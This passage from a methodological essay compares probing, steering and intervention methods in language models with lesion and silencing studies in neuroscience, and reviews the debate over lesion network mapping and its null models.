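| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to do both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods detect concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. Choosing an autoencoder feature by how well it detects the concept, rather than by its label, greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

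*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of this gap. It distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that promote particular words in the output, and finds that few do both. Input features are mostly in the early layers and output features in the late ones. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either had no useful effect or made the model write "school" over and over. Amplifying another made the model write fluently about hair, although the words that activated it had no apparent link to the subject. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

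Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive what a direction needs in order to steer. For a small push v, the change in the probability that the next word expresses the concept is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

J converts a change in the activations into changes in the scores of all possible next words, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first term measures how much the push affects the output. The second depends on the context. If the concept's words have a total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but only about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand. The third measures whether the push favours the concept's words. None of the terms measures how well a probe can classify texts along v.

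Across four models and 50 concepts, a low first term reduced the steering effect by 84% and a low second term reduced it by 95%. A poor third term could make steering suppress the concept. The same direction can therefore work in one context and fail in another.

For some concepts, the same direction can be used to detect the concept and to control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) reports one in a small Gemma model for a choice of output format. Adding it removed unwanted formatting marks from every answer, and 100 random directions had no such effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that a direction separating two languages can also switch the language of a model's replies, though deleting it doesn't erase the distinction between the languages.

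Galeone and colleagues got a very different result for invented facts. A probe perfectly separated questions about places that don't exist, such as "Norlandia", from questions about real places. But pushing the model along the difference between its average activations for the two kinds of question made it invent more answers, not fewer. The model also did not refuse more often when they amplified, by up to 50 times, an autoencoder feature that responded to unknown names.

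The mismatch also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode relations such as which category a thing belongs to. The relations were readable in all four, but in the largest, Qwen3 14B, editing them often had little effect on the words it predicted. Probes can also give a less precise location than interventions. In an image-and-text model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe worked throughout the first 16 layers, while intervention had its largest effect at one of those layers.

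The most relevant of these experiments for audits concerns truthfulness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a truth probe into autoencoder features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily those that drove the model's behaviour. Considering how active each feature was helped the researchers find more of the influential features, but they still needed to intervene to confirm which features were influential.

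### Causal abstraction as a standard of proof

Supporters of this view think readability is not enough, so they need to say what would be. The most demanding answer is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote *AxBench*, and others began to develop in 2021. It requires an explanation of a network to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, stores their sum S in a certain set of activations, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which S is 3 and the answer is 6, and on 4, 5 and 6, for which S is 9. They then copy the activations that supposedly hold S from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it still answers 6, those activations don't play the role of S, even if a probe can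 read S from them perfectly. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the prediction is correct.

The test requires the explanation to predict the exact output after an intervention. This is stricter than asking whether the intervention changes something, because damage to almost any important part will do that. As with any patching experiment, a pass applies only to the kinds of input the researcher tried. The method also needs an explicit hypothesis about the steps of the computation, which is easy to write down for addition but much harder for something like deception.

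### A sign need not be a cause

The main objection to this view is that a probe can be useful for monitoring even if it detects only a side effect. Likewise, a typical neuron in LIP would predict a monkey's next choice better than one in MT, even if silencing LIP made no difference to the choice.

Results from language models support the objection. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a simple classifier that counted words in the text scored 0.914 at detecting concepts, close to the best methods, without using the model's activations. Galeone and colleagues' probe could trigger a warning when a user asks about a place that doesn't exist, whether or not anyone can steer the model with it. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with a strong influence on the output, steering improved by 17% to 118% depending on the model, but detection became about 3% less accurate, a slight loss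 for someone who only wants a detector.

Supporters of intervention can accept all this and still object to what people conclude from a detector. A monitor only has to predict behaviour, but an auditor who reports that a model has a hidden goal is making a claim about what causes its behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone can't establish.

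## The view that interventions mislead too, so several methods must agree

An intervention can also mislead researchers about what causes a behaviour. The experiments on LIP showed that other areas can compensate for the loss of a part, which hides its role. Conversely, changing one part can disrupt a second, and researchers can then credit the first with the second part's job. People who hold the third view therefore look for agreement between methods that go wrong for different reasons, and don't treat any single experiment as proof.

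### Sudden silencing can disrupt other areas

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat learned its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already found that rats keep this skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. Yet silencing the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol made them perform far worse, although the drug reached much less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. One of these rats later had a permanent lesion, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before. It had not practised in between, so it had not relearned the skill.

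To find out why, the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better mapped. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, an area essential for song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. Injecting the drug just above Nif had no effect, so leakage into HVC probably didn't cause the breakdown. But birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

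The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, and saw what happened in the four birds that lost most of it:

1. HVC lost its excitatory input, and its spontaneous activity dropped sharply.
2. The birds sang again after about an hour. Some of their songs were badly degraded, and HVC's activity during singing no longer followed its usual pattern.
3. HVC recovered without Nif. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity by the third.

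A simulation reproduced this recovery by making HVC neurons more excitable when they fired too little, though other mechanisms could also explain it. Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its input only to keep another area working, and "instructive" if it supplies information that the behaviour depends on. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, but a researcher who had only silenced it would have thought it was instructive.

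Smaller disturbances may do no harm. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers shone light for 200 milliseconds on the ends of Nif's fibres in HVC while four birds sang, and the songs did not measurably change.

### Damage can depress distant regions

Neurologists have known about a related problem since the early 20th century, when Constantin von Monakow described diaschisis. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* defines it as a fall in activity, blood flow or metabolism in an intact region connected to a damaged one. The intact region loses some of its usual input, which upsets its balance of excitation and inhibition. In the most common form, a stroke on one side of the cerebrum reduces activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. If the patient becomes clumsy, a researcher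 who looks only at the damaged tissue may attribute the clumsiness to the wrong region.

Diaschisis is consistent with the idea behind lesion network mapping that symptoms arise from circuits, but it weakens claims that tie a symptom to a single location. Researchers also have no standard way to correct for it, because estimates of how often it occurs vary widely with the time since the stroke, the type of scan and the definition used.

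Lesions can also kill cells outside the targeted area. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) destroyed the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice and found that many neurons in the visual thalamus had died too (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*). So a permanent lesion is not a clean standard for judging temporary silencing.

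Their solution was to silence V1 with light on two different schedules in the same 13 mice, which had learned to detect faint patterns:

| Stage | When V1 was silenced | Performance with V1 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A third of trials | Severely impaired |
| 2 | Whole sessions, for six days | Largely recovered by the first full day |
| 3 | A third of trials again | Impaired again |

The third stage counts against the possibility, still open after the second, that V1 was merely permissive and another area had adjusted to its absence, as HVC had adjusted to losing Nif. In that case the mice should have coped in the third stage, and they did not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on V1 and can switch to another route when it stays silent. The light reduced V1's firing by only about three quarters, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. However,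 mice that had lost V1 altogether also recovered much of their performance.

### A part that only one task needs

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of a processor that engineers understand completely, the one in an early Atari games console. In the simulation, they could remove a part without disturbing anything else. They removed the processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start.

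Removing 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and removing another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games, including some that only *Donkey Kong* needed. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to use and the others did not, so none of them has a function specific to *Donkey Kong*.

With only three games, a transistor can easily seem specific to one of them by chance. If 30% of all games need a certain transistor, the chance that exactly one of three randomly chosen games needs it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44%. Testing more games would show that many of these transistors aren't specific to one game, but it still wouldn't reveal that a transistor helps to add numbers.

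Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. They acknowledge that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than this chip, so removing a brain region may reveal more than removing a transistor. Still, the simulated chip does not adapt to damage, so neither compensation nor recovery can explain the mistake.

### Networks that compensate at once

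A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can't heal as HVC did, but it can compensate within a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the word the model chooses. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers react.

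For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. After an ablation, a later layer often contributed more than usual, and some of the last layers, which normally lower the chosen word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer there that adds 2 points to the score would lower the score by only about 0.6.

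McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to show why an ablation with no effect is ambiguous. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the part under test and normally equals the input u, and f is a later part that reacts to x:

- If f = −x, the later part always cancels the first, and y is 0 whether or not x is there.
- If f is 0 when x = u but becomes u when x is missing, the later part is a backup, and y is u whether or not x is there.

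Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although x contributes nothing in the first case and normally produces the output in the second. A researcher who also records f can tell the two cases apart.

Another solution is to remove both parts together. *Methods matter* describes this in monkeys, which have two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary problem, but destroying both causes a lasting one. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs.

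Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they tested, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when the researchers doubled it, and could add some of it back when they removed it. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a layer's normal response to its input, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that the two effects could have separate causes.

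### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the results of one intervention predict the results of another. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching meant to find the layers that carry a fact. For example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to see which layers restore the answer.

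If these layers store the fact, they should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They used ROME, a method that rewrites one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

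ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. In harder tests, with other editing methods and with other goals such as erasing a fact, tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where information travels during a run, while editing finds where a change can override that information. One altered layer may be able to override several others, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer originally held the fact.

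### Patching can wake a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations rather than a whole layer, hoping to isolate one concept. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no influence on the output. The second would have one but is always zero, so the third does all the work.

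An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose a researcher patches the second run into the first, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

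The patch has exactly the effect the researcher hoped for, but its direction doesn't include h₃, the only unit that normally affects the output. The patch used the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues suggest checking for this by removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patching again. Here that leaves h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the new patch has no effect, which shows that the first result was an illusion.

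*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment that silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. Other cells that had been quiet became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place. The newly active cells may have contributed as much to this loss as the silenced ones.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others argued that such effects could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". A pathway that is dormant on the tested inputs is still part of the network, and other inputs might activate it. This matters if the question is what a model could do, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that pathway.

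Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made the dispute measurable by comparing patches along learned directions with patches that copy the whole state at the same place. In a small model reading film reviews, copying the whole final state had exactly the same effect as changing the review. Copying one learned direction had about three times that effect. To a first approximation, the effects of the separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have had an opposite effect about twice as large as that of changing the review.

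The excess came mostly from the usual training method, which rewards a patch for changing the output as much as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. In some places, a learned direction worked even though copying the whole state had no detectable effect. They recommend reporting the whole-state result next to any learned one. That comparison would not catch the illusion in the three-unit network, because copying its whole state also changes the output from 1 to 5, though the check by Makelov and colleagues does catch it.

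An intervention can also create activations that no input would produce. In the three-unit network, h₁ and h₃ always match in normal use, so (3, 2, 1) can never occur. In recent work summarised by Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless unnatural activations, which do not affect behaviour, from ones that activate hidden pathways. Checking for unusually large changes isn't enough, because the misleading patch in the example is only half as long as the natural difference between the two runs.

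### Different explanations can pass the same test

Causal abstraction, the demanding standard from the previous section, has a deeper problem because it relies on a map that translates activations into the steps of a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

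This can happen with the network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis was that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum, S, before adding the third. Suppose the activations hold only the three separate numbers. A flexible map can read 1, 2 and 3 from them and add the first two itself. To replace S = 3 with S = 9, it can insert the activations that the network would have for 4, 5 and 3. The network then outputs 12, as predicted. The hypothesis passes the test even though the map did the addition, and the rival hypothesis that the network adds the last two numbers first could pass in the same way.

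Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but that assumes models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception among the causal variables found in large pretrained language models, though there is one in small recurrent networks. Neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. Linear maps also don't fully prevent the problem, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects with a single direction, the simplest linear case.

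Averaging can also hide errors. Causal scrubbing is a test that replaces the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model performs as well as before. According to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a wrong explanation can pass if the replacement improves performance on some inputs and worsens it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

### When methods share a flaw

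Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose 20% of the parts a researcher tests matter for a behaviour, and each of two methods detects 80% of those parts but wrongly flags 20% of the others. A part flagged by one method has a 50% chance of mattering. If both methods flag it and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 80%. But if the second method repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, their agreement raises the chance to only 57%.

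In the rat experiments, two methods agreed but shared a flaw, which was that both changed the motor cortex's output suddenly. Otchy and colleagues also stimulated the motor cortex of another five rats with light, and this disrupted the lever-pressing skill just as muscimol had. Because muscimol silenced neurons and light excited them, the agreement looked like strong evidence that the skill depended on the motor cortex. But rats kept the skill after permanent lesions, when the brain had days to adjust.

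Other flaws are common to a whole family of methods. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out that every way of silencing tissue risks either spilling into neighbouring areas or sparing enough of the target for it to keep working. In a language model, later layers can compensate whether a component is set to zero or replaced with its average. Two patching methods that both favour larger effects can also agree on an inflated estimate. Counting the methods that agree is therefore less useful than asking what flaw they could all share.

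Supporters of the second view can reply that better interventions usually correct misleading ones. For example, Makelov and colleagues exposed their illusion with another patch, and Quintana and colleagues resolved the role of V1 by changing when they silenced it. But recordings were essential in other cases. Without recordings from HVC, the team studying songbirds would have had no explanation for its two conflicting results.

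Requiring every method to agree would also be too strict. Brief and prolonged silencing of V1 gave opposite results, but both make sense if mice normally use V1 and can learn to do without it. Together, the results were therefore more informative than either was alone. But researchers can explain almost any disagreement afterwards, so such an explanation is more convincing if they state in advance what each method should find, including where the methods should disagree.

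## Whether connectivity maps say anything specific to a condition

Several methods may agree only because they share a component. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) argued that this had happened in a decade of research on brain damage. Lesion network maps of addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and many other conditions look alike, and the team traced the similarity to the normative connectome used to make all of them. More than 200 published studies and at least seven ongoing clinical trials rely on lesion network mapping, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

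If the critics are right, a map of "the addiction network" could describe healthy brains accurately and still reveal nothing about addiction. Researchers can check this with a null model, which shows what a method returns when there is nothing to find. Several groups have done so for lesion network mapping, with conflicting results. Tools for interpreting AI models need the same check.

### From lesions to a map

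Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping in 2015. It has three steps:

1. The researcher draws each patient's lesion on a standard brain template.
2. For each of about 1,000 healthy people, the researcher correlates the average resting signal inside the lesion's outline with the signal in every other voxel. A t-test then combines the 1,000 results into one map for that lesion, showing where the average correlation differs from zero.
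3. The researcher combines the maps of all patients with the condition, either by averaging them or by keeping the voxels that connect to most of the lesions, for example 75% of them.

The scans come from healthy people because a patient's dead tissue no longer produces a signal to correlate. The patient contributes only the outline of the lesion to the second step.

A common threshold for the t-test, |t| > 7, is less strict than it seems because t grows with the square root of the number of people. With 1,000 people, a connection passes once its average is 0.22 standard deviations from zero (7 divided by 31.6). If the correlation varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of just 0.044 is enough. A well-connected region will pass the threshold for a great many lesions, wherever they are.

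### One matrix, added up row by row

Since the healthy scans never change, researchers can compute all the correlations in advance. Divide the brain into regions and let C be the matrix whose entry C_ir is the average correlation between regions i and r. A patient with a lesion in region i then contributes row i of C, and a lesion that covers several regions contributes the average of their rows. The final map is the sum over patients:

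LNM = Σ(M × C)

Each row of M represents one patient, with a 1 in the column of the damaged region and 0 elsewhere. If the lesion covers several regions, their columns hold equal fractions instead. Van den Heuvel and colleagues compared this shortcut with the standard software on 200 lesions, half of them synthetic, and the two methods' maps had an average correlation of 0.96. The shortcut took less than ten seconds to do a job that took the standard software 10 to 12 hours.

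A hypothetical brain with seven regions illustrates the effect of the sum. Region 7 is a hub that correlates at 0.5 with each of the other six, which correlate at 0.15 with each other. Condition X damages regions 1 to 3, and condition Y damages regions 4 to 6.

| Region | Score in the map of X | Score in the map of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Regions 1 to 3 | 1 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.3 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 |
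| Regions 4 to 6 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | 1 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.3 |

The hub ranks highest in both maps, although no lesion touched it and the two conditions share no damage. A researcher looking for the peak would conclude that X and Y are both disorders of the hub and might propose stimulating it in both.

The two maps aren't identical, however, and splitting the sum into two parts shows what distinguishes them. Let n_i be the number of lesions in region i, let n̄ be the average of these numbers over all the regions that lesions can hit, and let D_r be the sum of region r's correlations with those regions. Then

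score of region r = n̄ × D_r + Σ (n_i − n̄) × C_ir

The first part is the degree of region r times a constant, so it has the same shape for every condition. (D_r includes the region's correlation of 1 with itself, which hardly matters in an atlas of 1,000 regions.) Anything specific to a condition must come from the second part, which depends on where the lesions are more or less common than average.

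If lesions fall at random, the second part is noise, and its size relative to the first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so quadrupling the sample halves it. As the sample grows, the map looks cleaner and replicates better because it approaches a map of degree. If every lesion is in the same place, the map is that region's row of C, which can be very distinctive. But researchers would hardly need a network to explain a symptom that always follows damage to one place. They developed the method for symptoms whose lesions are scattered, and in those cases the map is closest to degree.

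The algebra proves that maps for different conditions can differ only because of their lesion locations, not that every condition must produce the same map. How much the locations change the map in practice depends on the data.

### What the published maps have in common

In December 2024, Van den Heuvel tried the method on schizophrenia and noticed that a published psychosis network looked like those for addiction and depression. His team later found 201 papers that used or discussed the method, and re-analysed 102 maps from 72 of them. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex in particular kept recurring, in up to 74% of the maps.

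Some maps for conditions with no obvious medical connection matched closely. A map for post-traumatic stress disorder correlated at 0.73 with one for cognitive decline after deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease. Maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and disrupted agency, in which people lose the sense of controlling their own movements, correlated with each other at between 0.62 and 0.89. Of the 102 maps, 78 had a significant trace of degree, and a few general properties of the connectome explained about 93% of the variance.

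The team then repeated the mapping with lesions that should not have produced a map specific to any condition. It moved the lesions used for the map of disrupted agency to random places 1,000 times, and the resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. A map made from a hundred lesions in patients with a mixture of symptoms had a correlation of 0.93 with the published map of recovery from addiction.

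In another test, the team kept the lesions but scrambled the connectome, so that each region had the same number of connections but to different regions. The new maps still correlated with the originals at 0.66 for neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space, and 0.94 for autism. This may be the most damaging result, because the method is supposed to depend on which regions connect to which.

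The average correlation between the published maps was 0.40 in absolute value, so a typical pair shared only about 16% of its variance. "Nearly identical", a common summary of the critique, describes the pairs that the team highlighted better than it describes the literature as a whole. However, differences in processing between studies would lower the correlation even if the underlying maps were the same.

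Maps could also look very different from one another and still fit the model behind the 93% figure. The model includes connectivity within modules (groups of closely linked regions) and the connectome's three main gradients, which separate sensory regions from the default network. A map confined to the visual network and one confined to the default network could therefore both fit the model well.

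About 16% of the studies use a variant that weights each patient's map by a symptom score instead of averaging the maps. Because standardised scores sum to zero, anything common to all the patients' maps cancels, including the part due to degree. But the result is still a weighted sum of the rows of C, and even random weights tend to reproduce the strongest patterns in C, with their sign determined by chance. That may be why maps of this type also resemble each other.

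### The defence of the method

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School, leading users of the method, answered the critics within weeks. According to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), they used real data to test whether the maps are specific to a disease or whether the mathematics makes them alike. They concluded that the maps are specific, and that the critics had left out specificity testing, which careful users include. This step compares the map of one condition with maps of lesions that cause other symptoms. Van den Heuvel replied that no additional test can overcome the basic problem, which is that every network comes from a single connectome.

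This reply seems to go too far. In the seven-region brain, subtracting the map of Y from the map of X gives 0 at the hub, 0.85 in regions 1 to 3 and −0.85 in regions 4 to 6, so the hub cancels out and the real difference remains. But that defends only the studies that based their conclusions on such a comparison. Fox told Askham that the group had never published a clear "methodological cookbook", and that readers could easily have missed how much depends on specificity testing.

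A different defence is that the shared pattern is itself informative. Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash, who proposed null models for the method in *Nature Neuroscience*, think it is biologically meaningful that the maps reproduce the brain's modules and other large-scale properties. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the original critique for the journal, also thinks the shared map may be worth explaining. She and her colleagues found that symptom-weighted maps of unrelated conditions also converge on a similar pattern.

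Simulated lesions placed at random produce much the same map as patients' lesions, so the map can't be evidence that damage connected to hubs contributes to many disorders, though it may well do so. A network shared across disorders would also be a poor reason to choose a particular target for a particular disease.

### A null model for every region

*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to fix the method. The usual rule keeps any voxel connected to at least 75% of the lesions, which favours hubs because they connect to a large share of any set of lesions. Cui and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each voxel. They moved the lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their size, shape and degree of overlap, and made a map each time. A voxel passes only if its real score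 is extreme compared with its 10,000 random scores.

The toy brain shows why this helps. Suppose 36 patients have condition X, each with one lesion, and the lesions are split equally between regions 1, 2 and 3. The hub scores 36 × 0.5 = 18 and region 1 scores 12 + 24 × 0.15 = 15.6, so the hub still comes first. If the 36 lesions are instead scattered at random over the six outer regions, the hub scores 18 every time, so its score in the patients is unremarkable. Region 1 averages 10.5 and reaches 15.6 only about 1% of the time.

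Cui and colleagues reported these results:

| Data | Number | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and its relay in the thalamus |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a structure involved in movement |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| Lesions from mixed conditions | 100 | Nothing |
| Synthetic lesions | 100 | Nothing |

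The first three rows show that the test can find networks, and the last two show that it does not produce them when there are none to find. The team's threshold was also very strict, since a voxel could pass only if none of the 10,000 random maps scored higher there.

The migraine result is harder to interpret. The migraine map was one of those that van den Heuvel and colleagues had singled out, so its failure supports their argument. But it was based on 11 places where earlier studies had found reduced grey matter, rather than on lesions, and a map made from so few points might have failed even if a migraine network exists.

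The successes may also reveal less about networks than they appear to. In the toy example, the regions that pass are the damaged ones, which a researcher could have found without a connectome by overlaying the lesions. Damage to the visual system causes visual deficits, so finding the visual cortex is only a sanity check. To show that the connectome adds something, researchers would need to find a region that few of the lesions touched and then confirm its role by another method.

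The team also did not report this test in its main text for all ten conditions whose lesions it had assembled. Addiction and alien limb syndrome, in which a hand seems to act by itself, are missing. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had used lesion sets for both conditions to show that random lesions give similar maps.

Cui and colleagues also compared two closely related groups, patients who don't realise that they are paralysed and patients who don't realise that they are blind. Lesions in both groups were connected to the same part of the cingulate cortex. After the team removed the shared pattern by regression, the remaining connectivity was mainly with the motor system in the first group and the visual system in the second.

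The team had no independent way to check a lesion map, so it then tried the method on working-memory experiments, where it knew roughly what to expect. Maps for words, faces and locations correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.80 before the regression and had almost no overlap afterwards. Each new map matched an appropriate term in a large database of brain scans, but only weakly, at 0.33 for "word", 0.19 for "face" and 0.13 for "spatial". The direction of these results is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

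Several of the researchers have roles in neurotechnology companies, and Hesheng Liu, who led the work, co-founded two. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, but they don't show that anything is wrong with the analysis.

### Why the null models disagree

Van den Heuvel and colleagues had tried null models themselves, with much less success. In one test, 70 of 78 maps could not be distinguished from those of random lesions. In another, which shuffled lesions while preserving how many fell in each module, 71 of 78 failed. The team concluded that null models are the wrong remedy. They argued that only the lesions can vary and that random lesions always produce similar maps, so the comparison never includes a meaningful range of alternatives.

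This objection is only partly convincing. At the hub of the toy brain, the random scores don't vary at all, which is why the test rules out the hub so easily. When random maps vary little, a real departure from them is easier to detect. A correlation of 0.84 with random maps also leaves 29% of a map's variance unexplained. That 29% may be signal or noise, and a correlation between whole maps can't be used to tell which. František Váša of King's College London, who was not involved in the critique, told The Transmitter when the critique appeared that the maps look very similar but are not identical.

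The choice of conditions may explain much of the disagreement. The 78 maps covered a wide range of disorders, many of them psychiatric. Of the four single conditions in the table above, the three that passed are closely tied to particular brain systems. Both findings could therefore be correct if maps are specific for some neurological symptoms but not for many psychiatric disorders.

The null models also ask different questions, depending on what they hold constant:

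| Comparison | What stays the same | What a map shows by passing |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions moved anywhere in the brain | Size, shape and overlap | The lesions are not in random places |
| Lesions shuffled between regions | Number in each module | The pattern is finer than "these modules suffered damage" |
| Real lesions that cause other symptoms | The places where strokes and injuries usually occur | The map differs from that of brain damage in general |
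| Lesions that cause a closely related symptom | Much of the impairment too | The map separates these two symptoms |

The first comparison, with randomly placed lesions, is the easiest to pass. Real strokes don't occur at random locations, so even a set of them with no symptom in common might pass. The 100 mixed lesions did not, which is somewhat reassuring. The second comparison may be too strict for a symptom such as blindness, because it preserves the concentration of lesions in the visual module, which could be what makes the map specific.

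The third test is the usual one for specificity, and its value depends on the control group. Cui and colleagues point out that a large pool of control lesions, for example 1,100 lesions that cause 26 different symptoms, covers the brain almost at random, which makes the test similar to the first. They prefer the fourth test.

Studies published since then have started to include these comparisons. In July 2026, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 cases of somatic symptoms with 97 lesions that had not caused such symptoms, and also with random points of the same size. Each control group compensates for a weakness in the other, since random points don't reflect where real lesions occur, and real lesions may have networks of their own.

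In November, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit*, which applied a related method to 105 people in their first episode of depression. They used spots where each person had unusually little grey matter for their age and sex, instead of lesions. They then moved these spots at random 10,000 times, keeping cortical spots in the cortex and deeper spots below it. A circuit survived this test, with positive connections to limbic regions and negative ones to hubs of the frontoparietal and default networks, and it reappeared in a second sample of 1,265 patients.

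The second sample alone would not have been convincing, because a map of degree also replicates extremely well. The random spots are better evidence of something beyond degree. But only a comparison with other diagnoses can show whether the circuit is specific to depression or common to psychiatric illness in general. Han and colleagues also caution that their spots are statistical departures from the norm, which need not have caused anything. Their evidence therefore lacks the main strength of lesion studies, in which the damage is a real intervention on the brain.

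### Probes that can learn almost any labels

Similarly, part of a language model probe's accuracy may have nothing to do with the property it is meant to detect. A linear probe on d activations can usually fit any assignment of two labels to its training examples if there are at most d + 1 examples. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a probe could perfectly separate 4,000 training statements labeled "honest" or "dishonest" even if the labels had been assigned at random.

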